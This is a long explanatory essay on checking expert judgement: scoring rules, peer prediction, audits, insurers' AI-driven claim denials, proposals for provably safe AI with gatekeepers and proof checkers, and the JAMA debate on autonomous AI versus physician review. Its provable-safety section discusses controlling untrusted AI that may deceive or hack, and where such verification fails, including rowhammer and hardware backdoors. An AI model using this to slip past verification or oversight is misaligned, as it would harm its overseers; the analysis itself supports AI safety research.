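| Report | Penalty if the patient relapses | Penalty if not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two penalties by 0.7 and 0.3. For any belief *q* and report *r*, it works out as:

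expected penalty = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The expert can't change q(1 − q), which reflects real uncertainty about the patient. The rest is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the report equals the belief. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the same expert would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 and only 0.30 by saying 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

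The Brier score penalizes experts for misreporting a probability, but an outsider can offer a bribe larger than the penalty. An expert who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 1 raises their expected penalty by 0.09 points. If a hospital charges $1,000 per point, the lie costs the expert $90 on average, so a bribe of $91 makes it profitable. Charging $10,000 per point raises the necessary bribe to just over $900, but few experts would accept work on those terms.

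The expected penalty grows with the square of the distance between the expert's report and true belief, so small distortions add little to it. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.01. An expert whose side income rises steadily with the reported risk will therefore always exaggerate a little. If the expert's true belief is q and the side income is *s* for each unit of reported probability, the most profitable report is q + s/2. The rule keeps the exaggeration small when the side income is small compared with the penalty, but it can't eliminate it.

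Scoring rules also need an outcome to compare with the prediction. This is a serious obstacle in the setting Murrie and colleagues studied, since an offender who stays locked up because of an expert's report has little chance to prove it wrong.

### When nobody learns the truth

When there is no outcome to check an expert's report against, peer prediction uses a second expert's report. It treats each report as a forecast of what the other expert will say and scores that forecast. A simple bonus for agreement would not work, because an expert who saw something rare would do better by giving the usual answer.

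Suppose two pathologists read the same slides. The clinic knows from past data that when one sees an abnormality, the other does too 70% of the time, and when one sees nothing, the other sees an abnormality 7.5% of the time. It uses each pathologist's report to forecast the probability that the colleague will report "abnormal", entering 0.7 if the report is "abnormal" and 0.075 if it is "normal". If the colleague is honest, a pathologist who sees an abnormality can expect a Brier penalty of 0.21 for reporting it and 0.60 for hiding it.

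That proviso is a serious weakness. If both pathologists agree to call every slide normal, each receives a penalty of only 0.006 (0.075²), far less than the penalty for honestly reporting an abnormality. Later versions subtract the agreement expected between reports on different slides, so that giving the same answer every time brings no reward. But two people who secretly ask the same chatbot will still agree on each slide and be rewarded for it. The scheme also relies on past data to set the forecasts, and somebody honest has to supply that data.

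### How far the other remedies go

Audits can work well when the auditor sees the raw data. Carlisle's results are the best example, and *Anaesthesia* has since tested a broader version of his approach. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how, for nine months from June 2023, the journal's editors asked for patient data and statistical code whenever they sent a trial out for peer review. An AI developer could demand the same before training on a hospital's records. To audit labels, Sehgal and colleagues suggest tracking workers across many studies, because a few workers account for most of the chatbot use. Removing the 5% of workers who used chatbots most would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if the platform could have identified them in advance.

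Independent labelling helps by separating the expert from whoever gains from the answer. The readers in the IDx-DR trial graded photographs without seeing the software's results, so they could not favour it case by case, even though its maker funded the study. Researchers who collect labels online can also make it harder for labellers to use chatbots. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied a post's text. The paper acknowledges that no such protocol can rule out AI use entirely.

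Disclosure is easier but less effective. If readers know who paid an expert, they can discount the opinion, but they have to guess by how much. In Murrie and colleagues' study, the size of the bias varied by instrument, so even a judge who knew about it would not have had a single correction to apply.

Removing the human reviewer, as some designers conclude they should, would end hurried signatures. But it would leave false trials and copied labels in the data, with one fewer person who might notice the results. It would also have changed little at Cigna, where, by the former employees' account, the list determined which claims to reject before any doctor signed. The people to question were those who wrote the list, and they worked for the company that saved money from it.

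Developers have interests too. UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, owns the company that built nH Predict, software that estimates how many days a patient's rehabilitation should take. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, internal documents set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time but that only 0.2% appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the software's true error rate could be much lower. But if the newsletter's account is right, the company had told the employees overseeing the software not to disagree with it. Replacing them with the software would have left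 the same company deciding how long a stay to pay for.

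## The proposal to rely on mathematical proof instead

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to come with a mathematical proof that they won't cause certain kinds of harm. A short computer program could check the proof, so nobody would have to take an expert's word for it. Engineers already use such proofs for some software and computer chips. Researchers disagree about whether the method can extend to machines that act on the physical world, such as insulin pumps.

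### Why trust a proof over a person?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward the boldest version of the proposal. They would build chips, drones and DNA synthesisers that work only after checking a proof that the next action is safe. They want proofs because they expect AI systems to surpass the best humans at hacking, deception and persuasion. A human reviewer could do little against such a system, but no system, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false mathematical statement.

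One example in the proposal is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety. The attack would fail if any one of these checks worked.

Omohundro has also argued that proof changes whom people have to trust. When an engineer certifies that a bridge design follows the safety rules, the public relies on someone who may be incompetent or corrupt. If the design comes with a formal proof that it follows the rules, the builder, the regulator and nearby residents can all run the same program to check it. The program gives the same result for the same proof every time, so it has no noise, and an employer's interests don't affect the result. It also checks every line, however fast it runs,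 unlike the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches.

Testing gives weaker assurance than a proof, which covers every case that its assumptions allow. Software that fails 0.3% of the time will pass 1,000 random tests in a row about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes that the cases in real use resemble the tests, and attackers look for cases that don't. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, adds that AI systems may exploit situations outside human experience, and points to Go programs that play at a superhuman level but have surprising weaknesses.

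### How an untrusted AI can write a trusted proof

Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, whether or not they trust the source of the answer.

Formal proofs have the same property. Each line must be either an agreed starting assumption (an axiom) or a consequence of earlier lines under a fixed rule. A checking program goes through the lines in order and rejects the proof if any line fails. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs. People can read a checker of that length carefully, even if the proof is far too long to read.

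Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a stated requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. This check is meant to work even if the AI that wrote the program and the proof is faulty or hostile. Users still have to trust the checker, the axioms and the hardware, but that requires much less trust than relying on the AI.

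The method has worked on real machines. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a UK research programme, describes a US military research project that put components with proofs of correctness into a crewed helicopter and other systems. The components, which included the operating system core seL4, held up under sustained attack by testers. However, people had to do most of the work of proving seL4 correct, an effort that Tegmark and Omohundro call gargantuan. The work has usually grown steeply with the size of the system.

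AI may make proofs much easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that when people wrote both the program and the specification, AI tools proved that the two matched in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When people wrote only the specification and AI had to write both the program and the proof, the success rate was 27%, 44% or 82%, depending on the programming language. These figures measure how often the program met the specification, but the specification may not describe what the user needed.

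### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general design for "guaranteed safe" systems, which have a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The specification defines what the system must or must not do. The verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification within the world model. Its result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

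The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. Where designers are uncertain, they should overestimate the range of what could happen, if possible.

People would first write the specification and, probably with help from AI, the world model. An AI system would then propose an action, or a program for choosing actions, together with a proof. If the checker accepted the proof, the action would go ahead. Otherwise the system would block it or switch to a simpler backup.

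In this design, no expert reviews individual decisions, but people still have to decide what counts as safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them find gaps in it. They compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company has to convince FDA experts that its product meets safety standards. Society would still agree on the standards for AI, but hardware would enforce them automatically.

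### A correct proof and a dangerous dose

An invented insulin controller shows how the components fit together. It is far simpler than any real dosing product, because it gives a single dose and nothing else affects the patient's glucose. The patient starts at 160 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). The specification requires glucose to stay at or above 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. Clinicians have told the designers that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 to 50 mg/dL, depending on the patient. The world model is therefore:

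final glucose = 160 − (k × dose), with k between 20 and 50

The proof uses the worst case. Glucose falls furthest when k is 50, so a dose is safe for everyone in the model if:

160 − (50 × dose) ≥ 70

Solving this gives a maximum dose of 90 / 50, or 1.8 units. Any dose up to 1.8 units is provably safe, regardless of how the AI arrived at it.

Now suppose the controller gives 1.8 units to a patient whose true figure is 80. The patient's glucose falls by 144, to 16 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause a coma or death. The mistake is in the range the clinicians supplied, not in the proof, so running the checker again would not find it. The clinicians may have based the range on adults, for example, when this patient is a small child who responds more strongly to each unit.

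The designers could avoid this by widening the range, but other patients would then get less insulin than they need.

| Largest fall per unit in the model (mg/dL) | Largest provably safe dose (units) | Final glucose if the true fall is 20 per unit (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | 124 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 130 |
| 80 | 1.125 | 137.5 |
| 120 | 0.75 | 145 |

If one clinician says the largest fall is 50 and another says 60, the designers can require a dose that is safe under both models, which means 1.5 units. Proof can handle that kind of disagreement, but it can't show that both clinicians are wrong and the figure should be 80. Someone needs measurements from patients to show that.

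The proof also assumes an accurate glucose meter. If the meter can read 20 mg/dL too high, a patient who appears to start at 160 may really start at 140. A dose of 1.8 units could then lower the patient's glucose to 50, even if the patient's response is within the clinicians' range.

The specification can be wrong too. A controller that never gave insulin would keep this patient's glucose above 70 but leave the diabetes untreated. Suppose the designers also require glucose to end at or below 120. A patient whose glucose falls by only 20 per unit then needs at least 2 units, but the safe maximum is still 1.8, so no single dose meets both requirements for everyone in the range. The designers would need medical judgement to choose between accepting a higher final glucose, measuring each patient's response first, and giving several small doses with checks in between.

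The problem remains when a probability replaces certainty. If clinicians estimate that only 1 patient in 1,000 has a figure above 50, the verifier can guarantee that a dose of 1.8 units will take at most 0.1% of patients below 70. But if the true share is 1 in 50, the risk is 2%, twenty times the guaranteed limit.

### Where the model and the world differ

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of these proposals. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules, while the harms that worry people happen in the physical world. He expects proofs to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

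Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that certain bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a broken transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, and notes that about half of all missions have failed. With perfect software, then, about 40 missions in 100 would still fail, instead of 50.

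Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence could not harm anyone, researchers would have to simulate its effects on the human body over years. In 2022, the leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also need accurate data on the body's starting state. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the similar objection that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

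In a comment published with Dickson's article, a reader replies that he has chosen an unreasonably difficult task. A much more realistic goal is to prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make certain known pathogens, since the machine can compare each order with a list. But biologists have to write the list, and any dangerous sequence they leave off would pass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro also made the harder claim, writing that design software should produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans.

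Dickson also doubts that AI will soon solve the modelling problem. He accepts that AI can help find proofs, but says the hardest work comes earlier, when people build the model and write the specification. The success rates in Tegmark's talk fit this view, because people had already written the specifications. Even if an AI produced an excellent model, someone would still have to compare it with the world.

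It is also hard to know whether a proof describes the actual machine. A buyer can check the proof that comes with a DNA synthesiser but can't see whether the factory changed a circuit or added a backdoor. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical machines would require continuous, intrusive inspections. These inspections would need some of the experts whom the proof was supposed to replace.

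Some of the people most worried about AI don't want to rely on proof either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would lead to human extinction. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, answers "No" and argues that a proof about an AI's behaviour may fail because people are wrong about how the world works.

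The page gives the example of rowhammer, an attack on ordinary computers. Suppose engineers prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't change memory cell 2. The program then rapidly changes cells 1 and 3 on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters cell 2. The proof was correct for the transistors in the diagram, but real transistors affect their neighbours. As with the insulin dose, checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

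### How defenders of proof reply

Omohundro answers Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers design them with simplified equations and tables of material strengths, yet millions of bridges are in daily use and some have stood for centuries. He concludes that imperfect models can support much more than short-lived approximations, provided engineers know where the models apply. He would translate the engineers' rules into a formal language and require a bridge-designing AI to prove it has followed them.

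Critics replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably make it do so while following every rule. Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice might not withstand a powerful AI with bad intentions. He proposes defining a class of attackers and proving that none of them can succeed. That would be a much stronger guarantee, but whoever defines the class could miss an attack, as the engineers in the memory example did.

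In a debate about the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six people, critics asked how anyone could prove that a ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial with a circuit diagram, in which power sources never fail, but a model based on fundamental physics would be impossibly complicated. Omohundro replied that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can bound their probability. He also proposed tamper-evident records of how each generator was built and maintained. These would partly answer Dickson's point about identifying the right machine, but a mechanic could still record a repair that never happened.

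Omohundro says he mainly wants to use proof for more ordinary purposes than deciding which DNA sequences are safe, such as making software and hardware that attackers can't exploit. This goal is easier to defend than the 2023 proposal, but it covers fewer of the dangers that motivated that proposal.

Other defenders use self-driving cars to show how a limited proof could help. In their design, a neural network chooses how to drive, and a simpler program with its own proof blocks any action that breaks formal driving rules. The rules cover only accidents that the car would cause, because no car can always avoid a driver who tries to hit it. Engineers would deal with sensor failures separately, by measuring how often they occur.

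Suppose such a car travels at 20 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 20 metres before it starts to brake and another 40 while stopping (20² / (2 × 5)). A rule that keeps it at least 60 metres from any stationary obstacle therefore provably leaves it enough room to stop. On ice, where it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 120 metres.

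Critics pointed out that roads can be slippery and pedestrians unpredictable. The defenders accepted that the car would be safe only "modulo assumptions", meaning if the stated assumptions hold. Researchers could list those assumptions openly and measure progress by how many they remove. Critics also doubt that a blocking program strict enough to guarantee safety would still let the car drive well, which is the same trade-off as in the insulin table.

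Both sides accept that a proof depends on its model, so they mainly disagree about how closely models can match the situations that matter. The match is closest in software, because a program is already a set of formal rules. It is much looser in medicine, where patients respond differently to the same dose and their condition can change from day to day.

### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59m to the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. According to Ammann, the programme's original aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

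ARIA has since changed the plan substantially. It had set aside £18m for a team to develop the machine-learning part of the system, but Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled the competition for that money shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had predicted, and he expected many of the skills he needed to appear without ARIA's help. ARIA instead put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

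By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann and become a technical adviser. Ammann's new plan, published in May, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA let the first round of projects on physical systems finish but dropped the planned second round, and it chose cybersecurity as the main application.

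ARIA is now giving £22m to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA requires applicants for further funding to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack their proofs cover. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA's side, leaves open whether these methods are ready for critical software at the necessary scale and speed. The programme is due to end in 2027.

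ARIA still hopes to make AI safe to use in fields that now require a human in the loop, and Ammann lists medical devices among the possible later applications. But she writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools that help people state what they know, including what they have never written down, and find hidden assumptions in a model. One of its teams, which works on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry as well as building mathematical models of those chains.

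## The argument that a reviewing physician makes good AI worse

A designer could justify removing the human reviewer without a mathematical proof, by showing that an AI system makes fewer mistakes alone than with a doctor checking its work. In August 2026, four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this will soon be true of much of medicine. Many physicians were furious, though some prominent ones accepted part of the argument.

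### Five tasks and a forecast

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla (2026) expect AI alone to provide better care than physicians using AI. They disagree with the usual view that AI should assist doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the phrase "augmented intelligence" to make that point, and the American College of Physicians says AI should not replace physicians' decisions. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians with AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

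Their claim covers only what they call cognitive work, so it leaves out surgery and childbirth. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, already match or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose some of their skill.

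They then argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone at a task, a person in or on the loop will probably make the results worse. They forecast that autonomous AI that outperforms people will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they exempt radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Such systems could also be ready before they are in use. Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that nobody has yet settled who will regulate them, answer for their mistakes or pay for them.

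Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual clinic that treats patients with AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose models did well in several of the studies the article cites. Curai still employs doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they fix

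Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *o* of its correct answers by replacing them with wrong ones. The error rate after review is:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first term is the AI's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review helps only if the total is less than e, which means that the corrections, ec, must outnumber the spoiled answers, (1 − e)o. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

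e > o / (c + o)

A reviewer who corrects 30% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers reduces total errors only when the AI's error rate is above 6.25% (0.02 / 0.32). The table shows this reviewer's effect on 1,000 cases as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
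| 6.25% | 62.5 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 62.5 |
| 3% | 30 | 9 | 19.4 | 40.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 19.8 | 26.8 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3 | 20 | 20.7 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. The same reviewer therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.8% in the first row but raises it from 3% to 4.0% in the third. The last row uses the example Emanuel gave Southwick, an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. To avoid making that system worse, this reviewer would have to spoil no more than about 3 in 10,000 correct answers.

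The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on c and o staying the same as the AI improves. A doctor who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right will probably overrule it less often, which lowers o. But the errors that remain may be the hardest to spot, which would lower c.

The formula also counts every error as equally bad. In the 3% row, the reviewer adds about 2.2 errors for each one they fix. Review would still reduce total harm if the errors fixed were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as those added. This could happen if the reviewer mostly caught dangerous drug combinations and mostly added unnecessary blood tests.

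A doctor doesn't have to review every case. Suppose that 18 of the 30 errors in the 3% row fall among the 100 cases where the software is least certain. A doctor who reviews only those 100 would fix about 5 errors and add fewer than 2, leaving 26 errors instead of the 40 that remain when the doctor reviews every case. This works only if the software's uncertainty is a good predictor of its errors.

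### What experiments on human-AI teams found

The main evidence that reviewers do harm comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. Some tested doctors, but others tested students or online workers. To compare results across different tasks, the paper expresses each one as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

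People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either when people alone beat the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI alone beat people (g = −0.54). Emanuel and colleagues rely on that last figure.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much this can vary. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If we treat the participants as reviewing the AI's answers, they changed at least 5% of its correct answers about hotels to wrong ones (4 of every 73) and corrected at least 63% of its errors about birds (17 of every 27). We therefore can't tell from an AI's accuracy alone whether review will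 help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. That is much closer to having a doctor in the loop than on the loop, although the *JAMA* article applies the finding to both. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

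The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Most of the 106 experiments used even older kinds of AI, so relying on them so heavily is inconsistent.

Newer evidence points the same way, however. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though other features of those experiments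 may explain this correlation. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the 74 papers behind the original 106 experiments and attributes the pessimistic result to experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, because people need practice and feedback to find out where a system tends to fail. But many hospitals have the same problem, since a doctor who overrules the software may never learn whether the decision was right.

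The evidence from medicine is less clear. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can help clinicians do better, but that the combination rarely beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The combination worked better when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the *JAMA* article cites this review as finding that physician-AI teams did not outperform AI alone. But a team that fails to beat the AI may have matched it, in which case review wastes the doctor's time without making the patient's diagnosis worse.

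Later studies are also inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, the odds of success for physicians with AI were 1.24 times those for AI alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the physicians could have made the results considerably worse or considerably better.

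Review clearly helped in at least one writing task. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of physician-revised AI drafts scored 4 or higher, compared with 65% of explanations written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that combining people and AI worked better for creating content than for making decisions. A doctor can improve one sentence of a letter and keep the rest, whereas changing a diagnosis replaces the whole answer.

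### How far AI is ahead of physicians

The *JAMA* argument applies only where AI alone is better than physicians alone. Two of the strongest comparisons of 2026 appeared in *Science* and *Nature*. In the *Science* study, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the triage notes from 76 real cases at a Boston emergency department. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two attending doctors. Its lead over the better doctor was about nine patients.

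The *Nature* study tested MIRA, a German system that questions patients, orders tests and writes treatment plans inside a simulated hospital record system. The cases were real emergencies, but a second AI played the patient, drawing its answers from the medical record. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA gave the documented diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists working under the same conditions and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and doctors in training.

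These comparisons support the claim that AI can beat physicians at diagnosis, but they don't show that a reviewing physician would have made it worse. MIRA's error rate was 12.2% and o1-preview's was 33%, both well above the 6.25% break-even in the table. The hypothetical reviewer in that example would have cut them to about 10% and 24%. Real doctors may correct fewer errors or change more correct answers to wrong ones, but we can't tell from the published comparisons. Newer models may also have lower error rates.

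Some of the other comparisons in the *JAMA* article put the physicians at a disadvantage. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Most doctors would consult at least one of these on a difficult case.

The article also cites two more relevant studies, in which physicians had help from AI. In one, according to epocrates, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using GPT-4 had 76%. The other is more persuasive because it involved 461 visits by real patients. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient and made their own recommendation, with access to the AI's. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that 77.1%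 of the AI's recommendations were optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'.

If we count every recommendation that was less than optimal as an error, and assume that the physicians reviewed the AI's advice, they must have replaced at least 13% of its good recommendations (10 of every 77) with worse ones. That is more than six times the 2% in the table. But some of the physicians may have ignored the AI's advice even though they had access to it, in which case the study mostly compares AI with physicians working alone.

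### Why doctors overrule correct answers

Emanuel and colleagues attribute much of the damage to algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. According to their figures, reported in Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found this aversion, even after people had learned that the algorithm was more accurate, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. The 75% is the share of studies that found some aversion, not the share of advice that experts reject, and the aversion may well have been small in many of those studies.

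Aversion raises o, but it also raises c, because a doctor who overrules the AI more often corrects more of its errors. A doctor who would be right in 80% of cases alone, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, disagrees with 20% of the AI's correct answers and knows the right answer in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If the doctor acts on half of these disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, o is 10%, c is 40% and the break-even is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. If the doctor is less averse and acts on only a tenth, o falls to 2% and c to 8%, but the break-even is still 20%.

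So persuading doctors to overrule less often would limit the harm they do to a good system, but it would not make them useful to a system with an error rate below 20%. For that, they have to act on a larger share of their disagreements when the AI is wrong than when it is right. This same doctor would produce the 2% and 30% in the earlier table by acting on 10% of their disagreements with correct answers and 37.5% of their disagreements with wrong ones. The break-even error rate would then fall to 6.25%.

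Doctors therefore need some way to tell AI's good answers from its bad ones. Simply making them trust it more isn't enough, since too much trust leads them to accept its errors (automation bias). Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor confidence scores, two seemingly obvious ways to help, made a significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together.

A designer could also combine the opinions of doctors and AI instead of letting one doctor overrule the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. The study used written cases, and few clinics could ask several doctors about every patient. But it shows that physicians who are a poor check on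 AI individually may still be right about things that AI gets wrong.

### What the critics answered

Many critics pointed to the Khoslas' investments. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replied that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome rebuttals by people without such interests if the journal applied the rule to everyone. The investments give readers good reason to check which studies the four authors included and which they set aside. But the investments do not affect the formula, and the authors did not carry out the meta-analyses they cite.

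Other critics said that medicine involves more than getting the answer right. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. Wachter compared physicians to doormen. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also accept parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he added that patients will probably continue to value what physicians do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment.

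That is a good reason to keep physicians, but not to let them change the AI's diagnosis. A doctor could explain a bad prognosis and help the patient choose between treatments without overruling the software. Prasad goes further and doubts that the person offering comfort has to be an oncologist, since a nurse could do it too.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied to Wachter that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone. They compared physician review to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which by their figures kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But the comparison reverses the roles, because the software in those cars backs up a human driver, while the dispute in medicine is about whether a physician should review the software's decisions.

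A more direct objection, from Ranji in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that many of the studies scored steps such as taking a history, choosing a test or following a guideline, often with simulated patients. Decades of research on health care quality show that doing better on such steps doesn't always lead to better health, and he cites a Kenyan trial in which AI improved the records but not the patients' outcomes. Whyte also objected that many of the studies were simulations and that not all of them support the claim they are cited for. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim unproven for the same reason.

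This objection is valid, because the formula is no use to a hospital if "error" means a departure from a guideline that makes little difference to patients. The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. But the objection applies equally to the case for oversight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from teams of people and AI, but that they too usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

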